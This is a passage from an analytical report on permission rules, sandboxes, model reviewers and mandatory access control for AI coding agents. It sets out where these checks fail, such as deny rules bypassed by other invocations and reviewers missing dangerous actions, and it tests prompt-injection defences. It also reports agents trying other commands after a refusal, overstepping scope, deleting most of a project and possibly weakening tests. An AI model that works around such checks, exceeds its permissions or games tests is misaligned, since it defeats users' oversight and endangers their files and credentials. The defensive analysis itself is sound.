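Users of JetBrains' coding agent Junie can write allowlist rules as regular expressions. Several examples in JetBrains' *Action Allowlist* accept a single argument and exclude spaces and the characters that join commands, as sudo's developers did to fix their log rule. The last example, which covers all git commands, accepts any text after the first argument and so loses most of that protection.

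Some agents let users test their rules. In Codex, a rule can include examples that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. Junie has a button that checks whether the rules cover a given command. Such tests would expose mistakes like one that Claude Code still permits. If a user tries to protect a folder with a deny rule for `Write` and the folder's path, Claude Code accepts the rule but never applies it, because it checks file changes only against `Edit` rules.

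### Permitted programs that run other code

A test runner or build tool that executes files the agent can edit poses the same problem as an editor permitted under sudo, so dana's rule for `npm test` allows whatever the project's test script does when the command runs.

One example rule in *Execution Policy Rules in Codex CLI* allows npm followed by either `test` or `run`. The comment beside it lists tests and a style check as matches, but `npm run` can start any script that the project defines.

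Remembered approvals widen the problem more in some products than in others. When dana tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it normally saves the rule for that repository. Codex saves an approved command in her personal rules, which it loads for every project. `npm test` runs a different script in each project, so approving it once in Codex also approves tests she has never seen.

Developers have closed some of these routes one at a time. A Claude Code rule for `find`, a program that searches for files, doesn't approve a search that also runs commands or deletes what it finds. For tools that prepare a development environment and then run a command inside it, Anthropic advises a separate rule for each inner command. Each precaution depends on somebody having noticed that a program can run others, so the developers maintain their own version of the sudo manual's list of programs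 with shell escapes.

JetBrains' coding agent, Junie, checks edits as well as commands. It asks before potentially dangerous edits because changing a build script can make the editor reload the project and execute the script. This works for a few build files that rarely change, but applying it to test files would mean constant questions from an agent that writes tests all day.

Cursor's reviewing model can read a script before deciding whether to let a command run it, which sudo never did. But the script may call other files, and Cursor warns that the model can allow an action the user would have blocked.

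Checks like these can also look like defects. *Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post about configuring Claude Code, describes a command line that changed directory and then ran git twice, triggering a permission prompt even though the user had allowed every part. The post attributes the prompt to a matcher that compares only the whole line. Claude Code's current documentation suggests that the prompt may have been a safety check. Claude Code asks for permission when a command enters a different directory and runs git there, because git can execute scripts stored in that directory. After a week of testing patterns, the blogger decided to allow all shell commands and deny a few dangerous ones.

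### A short list of forbidden commands

That configuration has the same form and the same weakness as the sudoers rule that let bill run everything except su and some shells. Anthropic explains that a deny rule doesn't match when a command invokes the same program in a different form, so the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Other programs with the same effect need their own rules. Zed, a code editor, also supports this configuration, since its denials apply even when the default is to allow everything.

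Chen and Lin tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found that 69.0 to 98.6 per cent did not fully block the file operations they were meant to block.

A denylist can still be a reasonable part of a configuration if something else enforces the limit. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex try to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published paper on immigration and social policy. They varied how much the agents knew about the original analysis, from the research question alone to the complete code. They cut off web access in all but one condition because an agent that found the code online would have spoiled the comparison.

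They describe their configuration as a whitelist of the commands the analyses needed. The published settings permit all shell commands, deny a few download programs by name and also turn on an operating-system sandbox. Each part does a different job:

| Part of the configuration | What it contributes | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for all shell commands | Lets the agent work unattended | It restricts nothing |
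| Denials for download programs | Refuses the most obvious way to fetch a file before anything starts | Other programs that can use the network |
| Sandbox | Limits files and network access for each shell command and everything it starts | The agent's built-in tools, such as web search |

UT Austin's slides on agent permissions separate what an agent can touch from when it must ask. Here the sandbox limits what shell commands can touch, and the rule allowing all of them means the agent never has to ask before running one. The deny rules add little enforcement beyond what a working sandbox already provides, although they may save the agent some failed attempts. The researchers still had to disable web search through the agent's own settings, because Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start.

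Claude Code exactly matched fewer than 1 per cent of the coefficients on average until it received the original code, and then it matched them all. It probably hadn't found the code earlier, which is consistent with the restrictions having held. But the experiment can't show which layer kept it from the code or whether it ever tried to find it.

### Variables and the rules themselves

Environment variables remain a gap, although a gate can check those that appear in the command. Claude Code's allow rules skip an assignment and match the rest of the command only if the variable is on a fixed list of safe ones, while its deny rules skip any assignment. It also prompts the user before running a command that changes the PATH.

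A variable set before a command starts doesn't appear in the command's text. In Claude Code, a project's settings file can supply such variables, and they still apply when the user starts Claude Code in a reduced mode that ignores the project's plugins and custom commands. The same permitted command can therefore behave differently in two projects, and nothing in the rule shows this. Sudo's solution was to start each command with a minimal environment, which would suit an agent less well because builds and tests often need the variables the user has set.

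Saltzer and Schroeder's question about who may change an access list has also become more pressing, because agents routinely edit files. Claude Code gives its settings directory special protection, and Cursor's sandbox protects Cursor's sensitive configuration files. But in the mode that bypasses permissions, Claude Code writes to its settings directory without asking, and Anthropic tells people to use that mode only in isolated environments.

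Cursor recommends that users who want to adjust its reviewing model ask the agent to write the instructions. This saves users from learning a configuration language, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that protection mechanisms should be easy to use. But it also lets the agent draft its own restrictions, so users should at least read what it writes.

Rules can also come from somebody else's project. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent, but it applies the allow rules only after the user confirms that she trusts the folder. Codex loads a project's rules only if the user has marked it as trusted.

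### Faults in the gate's own code

Researchers have published vulnerabilities in the checks that control which commands agents can run. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-54131* describes one that let commands outside Cursor's allowlist run without approval until Cursor's developers fixed it.

Other faults arise when people answer permission prompts. Some of Claude Code's file prompts let a user type a comment before answering. Until version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field discarded the comment and approved the action for the rest of the session, which no pattern in a rules file could have prevented.

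Gates also change much faster than sudo does. Soldani (2026) checked his *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against version 2.1.241 on 23 August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November, an average of one version number a day. Some changes in this period closed gaps. Since version 2.1.257, for example, Claude Code has checked the files a command redirects input from.

Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to analyse and test completely. A gate that interprets shell language, tracks links, applies several modes and changes daily falls far short of that standard. Users also struggle to keep up. Soldani lists 21 widely repeated claims about Claude Code that were wrong, incomplete or the opposite of the truth when he checked them.

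### The case for command rules

These faults matter most when something is trying to get past the rules. An agent that has misjudged its task usually proposes a command in its ordinary form, and Anthropic says a deny or ask rule covers "the invocation Claude usually produces". A rule that requires approval before the agent publishes code or deletes files can therefore stop a common accident, though it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Cursor has a separate setting that prevents the agent from deleting files automatically in modes that would otherwise allow it.

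This protection is weaker if the agent responds to a refusal by trying another command, as the agents in the previous section often did. Codex and Claude Code let users discourage this by explaining the refusal. A Codex rule can include a reason, which Codex may show when it refuses the command, and OpenAI recommends naming an alternative where there is one. In Claude Code, a user who rejects a request can attach a comment, which the model receives as the reason.

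Allow rules also remove unnecessary approval requests. OpenAI (2026) describes its internal use of Codex and gives sample rules that let the agent view proposed code changes on GitHub and inspect running services without approval. Other rules can block dangerous commands or require a review. With fewer routine requests, people should have more attention for the risky ones.

The gate also leaves a record. OpenAI's security staff use Codex logs to investigate alerts because the logs contain the user's request and the approval decisions as well as the commands, while an ordinary system log might show only that a process started. Soldani notes that each event logged in Claude Code carries an identifier for the prompt that led to it, so an investigator can trace everything that followed from one instruction. Sudo's log served partly to deter colleagues, whereas an agent's log probably deters nobody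 but helps people find out whether an action was a mistake and which rule allowed it.

There is little direct evidence of how large these benefits are. OpenAI's account contains no figures for accidents prevented or prompts avoided. Qu and colleagues ran their experiments without permission gates, so the results can't show how many out-of-scope actions a typical set of rules would catch. Running the same scenarios with the rules on would be a fairly simple test. For now, the case for command rules is based mainly on how ordinary mistakes happen and on the experience of the companies that sell the agents.

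## What do people do when agent rules get in the way?

Many people approve almost every request, save permissions much broader than they need, or turn the requests off. Administrators did something similar when they got past an SELinux denial by adding an exemption far broader than the problem required. Agents usually interrupt with a question rather than a refusal, and the user can often answer it and create the exemption with the same keypress.

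### What the approval rate shows

Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* attributes the figure to telemetry, which is usage data that the company's software sends back. Neither article gives a sample size or period.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 990, or 99 per cent, while someone who approves everything approves 100 per cent, so the overall rate barely distinguishes them. An approval rate of 93 per cent is lower than both.

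Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 per cent. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But a plan contains many choices, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, so we wouldn't expect the two rates to match even if people read plans and other requests with equal care.

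Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic describes in the same announcement. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

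The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most developers, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product. If the testers who reached 50 requests were also the fastest clickers, that would explain part of the fall. Even so, we'd expect a fall during the session from approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they get more of them.

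### How often people skip the prompts

By mid-2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. This figure includes both people who once stopped the questions about a harmless command and people who never see a question.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. For comparison, about 15 per cent of the Fedora machines that reported to Smolt in December 2008 had SELinux off. Sessions and machines are different units, though, and some of the sessions may have run in disposable containers, where skipping permission prompts is much less risky.

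Users have also been writing broad rules. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 per cent allowed every shell command and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited use of the shell. Otherwise, about a quarter of all users did.

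Some people who skip permission prompts still supervise the agent. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step. This only works if they notice problems in time, which is harder when the agent writes long commands or several agents run at once.

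Outside researchers have little data to check against Anthropic's. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covers 10,008 public repositories, but its search for permission settings found only 31 genuine matches, so its headline figure of under 1 per cent is only indicative. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using settings files to compare projects that give agents a lot of autonomy with those that supervise them closely. That comparison would miss rules people keep outside the repository, including the approvals Codex saves in a user's personal settings.

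### Rules written as instructions

Public repositories contain many more rules written in ordinary language. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, where developers tell the agent how to work on the project. A developer can write "never commit secrets" there, but if the model ignores the sentence, nothing else blocks the commit.

For *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026 to find out how many of their security rules Claude Code could have enforced with its built-in controls. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" or "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. The model then classified each rule by whether a permission rule, sandbox setting or other built-in control could enforce it without extra code. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180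 extracts to check the model's classifications.

The model found a matching control for 16.6 per cent of the security rules, but it often counted partial matches. When the control had to cover the whole rule, including any conditions, the estimate based on the practitioners' labels was 4.4 per cent.

"Do not run rails credentials" has a matching permission rule, because a deny rule can block that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, because permission rules match commands and file paths but don't examine what a commit contains. "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" also has no exact match, because a rule can block publishing or ask for approval every time, but it can't check whether a release is being cut.

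So most of these developers hadn't overlooked a setting that would have worked. The strict standard may still understate what a team could achieve, since the team could deny the agent `npm publish` altogether and have a person publish each release. Yan's main criticism is that developers get no feedback. Enforceable and unenforceable rules look the same in the file, and Claude Code doesn't show which are which.

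The percentages cover only the rules that the program extracted, and a check of 50 complete files suggested that it missed about a third. Most of the projects were recent and little known. Yan also didn't examine whether teams had turned on the matching controls or enforced their rules in some other way.

It is harder to say how much a written rule changes an agent's behaviour. Lim and Neo found that an instruction can work completely on some models but not on others. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) set out to compare a 278-word rules file with an enforcing gate. A mistake in the script left the gate on in both conditions at three of the test's boundaries, so the experiment couldn't show what the file did by itself at those boundaries.

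### What the misuse reports add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 290 public reports of agents misusing files mentioned earlier. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and consist of 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it, often because it showed a command but not which files the command would change. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Some reports had both problems.

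We can't tell from these numbers how dangerous automatic approval is, because people report lost files but not the sessions in which they approved everything and nothing went wrong. The reports are more useful for showing how harm happens. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

Measurements by Zhong and colleagues suggest there is a range of options between frequent approvals and unrestricted access, although they call the choice a dilemma. On 112 simple file tasks, Codex needed the user's input 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code, 1.3 for Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini. Codex kept the number down by letting commands write anywhere in the project and asking only when one had to run outside its sandbox. That write access leaves the project's own files exposed.

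### A week of saved approvals

Telling an agent not to ask again is much like using audit2allow to turn a logged denial into an SELinux rule. In both cases, the person needs one action now, but the rule permits a wider set of actions indefinitely. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex request to replace one word in one file. The user could approve just that command, or also tell Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, which can edit any file the user can write to.

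To loosen an SELinux policy, an administrator has to run audit2allow and install the result, which gives him a little time to reconsider. An agent's user gets the option to loosen the rules while she is waiting for the agent to continue.

Suppose dana spends a week improving the website with Claude Code. She approves the first command of each kind. When Claude Code asks about a slightly different version, she adds a rule broad enough to cover both.

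| Day | What the agent needs to do | When the need ends | The rule she adds | What the rule permits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Run the website's tests | The tests pass | `Bash(npm test *)` | Whatever the test files contain |
| Tuesday | Run a script that finds broken links | The script finishes | `Bash(python3 *)` | Any Python program, including one the agent has just written |
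| Wednesday | Send one branch to the company's repository | The branch arrives | `Bash(git push *)` | Sending any branch to any repository her credentials can reach |
| Thursday | Install one missing package | The package is in place | `Bash(npm install *)` | Installing any package, with any scripts it runs |
| Friday | Fetch a page from the test site | The page arrives | `Bash(curl *)` | Exchanging data with any address |

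Each rule is an understandable response to an interruption, and together they may spare dana dozens of questions. By the following Monday, all five original needs have ended, but the rules remain. As in her sudoers list, the Python rule makes the other four almost irrelevant, and she has given the agent nearly all her own access without ever deciding to. If the agent now misjudges a task or follows a planted instruction, it can probably act without asking her, unless a sandbox or another rule stops it.

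### Permissions that expire with a subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes making such permissions temporary. Its system, PORTICO, checks an agent's tool calls against a contract for the task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end a temporary permission.

In the paper's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to `api.py` and carry it through to a second file, `serialization.py`:

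1. The agent starts with access to `api.py`, its test file and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests access to `serialization.py`. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles, which are tokens tied to this file, the permitted operations and this particular grant.
4. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
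5. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handles.
6. If the agent tries to use one of them again, PORTICO refuses.

In PORTICO, the agent can't end or extend a permission by announcing that it has finished a subtask. PORTICO relies instead on trusted events, such as the result of a test it started itself.

Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of expiry by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both versions completed all ten runs of a test. In each run, the agent then tried to reread a file after its permission to do so should have ended. PORTICO refused every attempt, while the other version allowed them all. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it doesn't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission in practice, because the test was set up to look for late attempts.

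Expiring permissions also reduced task success. In 37 coding tasks, many of which required extra files, agents succeeded in 87 per cent of runs under PORTICO and 97 per cent under a fixed allowlist. They stayed within scope in every run under PORTICO, compared with 92 per cent under the allowlist. When agents couldn't request more than their initial permissions, success fell to 21 per cent, so people would probably switch off a narrow list that had no way to extend it.

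In further tests, agents completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model under PORTICO, and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Under PORTICO, some permissions ended too early, and sometimes the model didn't request a new one. Somebody also has to write a contract for each task, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how much work that takes.

For dana, expiry would suit the permission to push a branch, which could end as soon as the branch arrived. Expiry would help less with Python, because PORTICO has to work out which files and network addresses a command will use. If PORTICO can't classify a command, it either refuses the command or requires explicit approval, which brings back the question dana was trying to avoid.

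### Fewer questions inside a sandbox

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission requests without saving a rule for each answer. Commands run freely inside it, and the user gets a request only when a command tries to reach something outside. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports 84 per cent fewer requests in the company's internal use, but doesn't give the number of users, the period or how the comparison was made. We also don't know whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

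The main objection is that ordinary work often needs something outside the sandbox. Package managers write to shared directories, for example, and some tests need hardware that the sandbox blocks. Zhong and colleagues counted 41 reports in which the sandbox either blocked legitimate commands or left valuable files exposed inside it. When a command fails, many products offer to run it again without the sandbox, and repeated offers lead some users to disable the sandbox entirely. This is the closest parallel to SELinux, because a real denial leads to a blanket exemption.

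### A model as the reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews many of the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Anthropic announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would use this mode from 14 August 2026, unless the user or administrator had chosen another default. Fedora made a similar change when people disliked its earlier policy, replacing it with the targeted policy.

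Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without review, and the reviewer checks most other actions. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad action, and it doesn't receive tool output, where an attacker might have planted instructions. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

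The review has two stages. The model first makes a quick decision, erring towards blocking, and then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. Anthropic reported these error rates:

| Test | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far | 6.6% | 17% |
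| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes false alarms rare but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because frequent false alarms would make the mode hard to use. The miss rate for overeager actions is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

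The reviewer did much better than the paid testers, blocking 89 per cent of the dangerous commands the testers saw. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. People mostly chose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

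Some of Anthropic's evidence is weaker. About 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the reviewer is useful. But mistaken blocks alone could produce that rate. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, a session with 25 of them has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one block.

While auto mode is on, Claude Code also sets aside any of dana's saved rules that would let arbitrary code run without review. That includes her Python rule, but her rule for `git push` would presumably still apply. The settings file doesn't change, so the Python rule takes effect again when she leaves auto mode.

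Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer may be a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Auto mode is therefore easiest to justify for people who would otherwise skip the questions altogether.

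### Shared policies and narrow exemptions

Specialists can also write the policy once for everyone, as Fedora's developers did for common services. Auto mode comes with more than twenty blocking rules and initially trusts only the repository in use. Employers can choose the mode for their staff, as the health company Garner Health did for all 550 employees. Anthropic argues that administrators should set a fixed boundary when users don't know enough to judge an exception, as is true of many office workers shown a shell command.

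The evidence for this remedy is thin. Anthropic's customer accounts describe who adopted a shared policy but don't compare incidents before and after. A central policy can't anticipate every task. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid policies contributed to 130 of the 290 reports, some by permitting too much and others by blocking work until users bypassed them. A mistake in a shared policy affects everyone who relies on it. In one Anthropic product, a check on approved network addresses was too broad and allowed data to leave until the company fixed it. Rashidi notes that none of the enforcement mechanisms in the survey deals with errors by policy writers.

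When a shared policy blocks something legitimate, exempting one tool does less damage than turning off the whole policy. Fedora's switch for the web server is the precedent, but there are no comparable figures on how often agent users choose a narrow exemption when one is available. Auto mode reviews riskier commands while keeping narrow exemptions, such as permission to run a code formatter.

This works only if the tool can do little, which isn't true of Python. On Tuesday dana could have allowed only the link-checking script, which would have been a much narrower permission if the agent couldn't edit the script.

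## Does enforcement below the shell, or mandatory policy, work better for agents?

Kernel-enforced limits on files and network connections apply to every command an agent runs, so they can contain mistakes and attacks that command rules miss. Dana's saved rule for Python would be much less dangerous in a sandbox, where a Python program could change only the files that the sandbox leaves writable. The kernel still can't check whether she wanted an action that the sandbox permits. Researchers have tried to partly solve this problem with mandatory rules based partly on where the agent's information came from.

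### The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code

Codex and Claude Code both rely on mechanisms that the operating system provides. On Linux, they start commands through bubblewrap, a small program that gives a process a restricted view of the machine. Codex adds a seccomp filter, and Claude Code has an optional one that blocks local sockets. On macOS, both use Apple's Seatbelt. Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits.

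The table compares the default settings on a user's own machine, as described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Files that commands can change | The workspace and temporary directories, except the workspace's `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` directories | The working directory and any directory the user adds |
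| Network access | None | None until the user approves a site |
| A command that needs more access | Codex asks for approval | Claude Code asks about the new site, or asks to run the command again outside the sandbox |
| Lasting exemptions | More writable directories, or network access for all commands | More writable directories, more sites, or programs that always run outside the sandbox |

Anthropic has since made a temporary directory writable for each user as well.

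Codex protects `.git` because that directory can hold scripts and settings that git acts on later, perhaps when dana runs git herself outside the sandbox. But an ordinary commit also writes to `.git`, so the agent needs approval to make one.

Claude Code restricts reading much less than writing. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost every file that dana can, including those holding her login keys and cloud credentials. Anthropic suggests denying access to those directories, but the user or administrator has to configure this. Until then, the network limit is the main protection for her credentials. Anthropic says a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because an agent with open network access could send out the keys it reads, and one that can write anywhere could change system files and escape.

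According to Anthropic, the sandbox covers only shell commands, so the built-in file tools, external tool servers and the user's own automatic scripts still run directly on the machine. The user can confine these too by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, although an organisation can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. On recent versions of Ubuntu, the sandbox may fail even with bubblewrap installed, because the default AppArmor policy stops bubblewrap from setting up its restricted view. An administrator then has to loosen that mandatory policy before the sandbox will work.

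An organisation can require the sandbox for all its developers and forbid retries outside it. But Anthropic gives administrators no way to lock the list of programs that always run outside the sandbox, so any developer can add to that list. The sandbox is therefore not fully mandatory by the definition used for SELinux and AppArmor, because the people it restricts can relax it.

Codex users can have a second model review requests to leave the sandbox. The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions. It denies critical ones and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Codex doesn't review actions that stay inside the sandbox.

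OpenAI's staff use Codex under a shared network policy that allows the sites OpenAI expects Codex to need, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Installing, testing and publishing

Suppose dana maintains a small JavaScript package that the website uses. She asks Claude Code to add a dependency, run the tests and publish a new version. The sandbox is on, and she has chosen the setting that runs sandboxed commands without asking.

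1. The agent runs `npm install`. The command has to contact the package registry, so Claude Code asks about that site and dana allows it. npm puts the new files in the project, which is writable. Any scripts in the package also run inside the sandbox.
2. The agent runs `npm test`. The tests need no further access, so they run without a question.
3. The agent runs `npm publish`. This contacts the same registry, which dana has already allowed. If her publishing credential is in a file in her home directory, the sandbox lets the command read it. The new version goes out without a question.

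The third step succeeds because Claude Code's proxy checks only the site's name. It doesn't decrypt the traffic, so permission to download from the registry is also permission to upload. Dana could prevent this with a deny rule for `npm publish`. A rule that requires her approval might not be enough because, according to Anthropic's documentation in June 2026, such rules applied only to commands that fell back to the normal permission process.

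| Step | What the sandbox can decide | What depends on dana's intent |
|---|---|---|
| Install | Which site the command contacts and where it writes | Whether this is the package she wanted |
| Test | Whether the tests stay inside the project and off the network | Whether the agent fixed the code or weakened the tests |
| Publish | Whether the command may contact the registry | Whether this version is ready and she wants it public |

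Codex's cloud version reduces the problem by installing dependencies in a separate setup phase, which has network access and any stored secrets. Before the agent starts work, Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network. The agent can then run the tests but has neither the connection nor the credential to publish, so somebody has to do that separately.

The web version of Claude Code sends code to GitHub through a proxy, using a credential that works only with that proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real credential. Like git-shell, it handles a few known requests, so it can check what each one would do, but it can't check whether the changes are good.

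### Mandatory rules for tool calls

A sandbox treats an upload the same way whether dana asked for it or the agent found the instruction on a stranger's web page. SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues released in January 2026, is meant to distinguish the two. It applies mandatory access control to tool calls by recording which information sources reached the agent before each call.

Like SELinux, SEAgent decides by labels. Each tool has five:

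| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | Local, external or physical things |
| What it does | Reads, writes or executes |
| How sensitive the operation is | Low, moderate or high |
| Whether its output is reliable | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Whether its output is private | General or personal |

Agents and databases have labels too. An agent from an unverified source, for example, is unfiltered.

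Suppose dana asks an agent to summarise her new messages, and a message from a stranger tells it to uninstall an app. SEAgent handles the request as follows:

1. It starts a graph with an arrow from dana to the agent.
2. The agent calls the tool that reads messages. SEAgent adds the tool to the graph, and when the messages arrive, it adds an arrow from the tool back to the agent.
3. The agent tries to call the tool that uninstalls apps. SEAgent adds an arrow from the agent to that tool and compares the graph with its policies before the tool runs.
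4. One policy forbids any path from a tool with external, unfiltered output to a tool that writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity. The graph contains such a path, so SEAgent refuses the call.

The path can pass through other agents, so SEAgent also catches an untrusted agent that uses a trusted one as a confused deputy.

A policy can allow a call, deny it or prompt the user. SEAgent checks the most specific policies first and applies the first match. If no policy matches, it allows the call, whereas SELinux would deny it. When prompted, the user can always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent policy that takes priority over the general ones. Dana could accumulate exemptions this way, much as she did with her saved command rules.

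SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each request. Otherwise, a web search in the morning could make it block an unrelated request in the afternoon. If a new request depends on earlier material, a separate model selects what to bring back, and SEAgent restores the matching arrows.

### How SEAgent performed

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent against prompt injection attacks on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They tested its performance on ordinary work with API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks that use 52 tools, and scored it by the share of tool calls that matched the correct answer.

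| Test | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, InjecAgent (range across categories) | 7.2–80.0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% |
| Correct calls, one tool | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| Correct calls, two tools | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct calls, three or more tools | 63.4% | 67.9% |
| Correct calls with SEAgent's memory on, two tools | 74.4% | 50.0% |

IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each tool in its own compartment, let through only 0.8 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks. But it made the correct calls only about 37 per cent of the time in tasks with two or more tools, so SEAgent's advantage is mainly that it interferes less with ordinary work.

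The last row of the table is less favourable to SEAgent, which scored 68.3 per cent overall with its memory component on, compared with 73.0 per cent for the unprotected agent. The researchers call this difference modest, but on two-tool tasks the score fell by 24 points. In a further test with several agents, SEAgent achieved more of the users' goals on mortgage tasks, 62.1 per cent against 50.0. That gain can't be evidence for mandatory access control, because the researchers had turned policy enforcement off.

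The researchers wrote all four policies to counter the kinds of attack they then tested. Most of the attacks use unfiltered text to trigger a risky tool call, which is what the policies forbid. The zero attack rate therefore depends largely on correct labels. A language model proposed these labels and people corrected them. An organisation would have to label every tool it adds in the same way.

The two false alarms in the API-Bank tests show the trade-off. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues write that a real deployment could label Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent the false alarms, but SEAgent would no longer protect the user against instructions that strangers plant in Wikipedia articles.

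Some legitimate requests also have the same graph as an attack. In one of the researchers' smart-home examples, the owner asks an agent to let her daughter into the house using an identity number from a message. The path from the message to the door is the same whether the number is the daughter's or one an intruder has substituted, so a rule that checks only paths has to allow both requests or refuse both.

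### One intent, typed tools and a shell

SEAgent's labels suit typed tools, which each do one job and take named arguments. A general shell tool can read a log, delete a website or send an email, so no single set of labels describes it well.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this affects the wording of a rule. A company lets an agent upload a status report but wants to keep its server inventory private. The agent could copy the inventory over the report and then upload the report. The upload command would be the same as for the original report, so the rule has to account for the earlier copy.

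They wrote the rule in Dogwood, a language from Amazon Web Services for rules about an agent's past tool calls:

| | Typed tools for copying and uploading | A general shell tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the log records about a copy | Its source and destination | The text of the command |
| The rule | Refuse to upload a file copied from the inventory in the last 24 hours and not rewritten since | Refuse to upload the report if one exact copy command ran in the last 24 hours |
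| The agent copies the file with a different command | Doesn't arise, because the copy tool is the only way | The rule misses it |
| The agent copies through an intermediate file | Needs a second rule | Dogwood can't express the rule |

The typed version is much closer to what the company wants, but it still misses chains of copies longer than the rule covers. Dogwood keeps a log of events, not a label on each file, so the author has to write a pattern for every chain of copies. If *m* tools can copy data and the rule covers up to *k* copies, it needs *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. With three such tools and up to four copies, that is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81, or 120.

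The author could instead forbid uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory. That rule covers every chain but also blocks harmless reports. Amazon's sandbox for Dogwood helps by recording the files that its built-in shell commands read and write, but it doesn't record them for other programs.

Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues propose, avoids the long list of patterns by labelling files. It handles each shell command in four steps:

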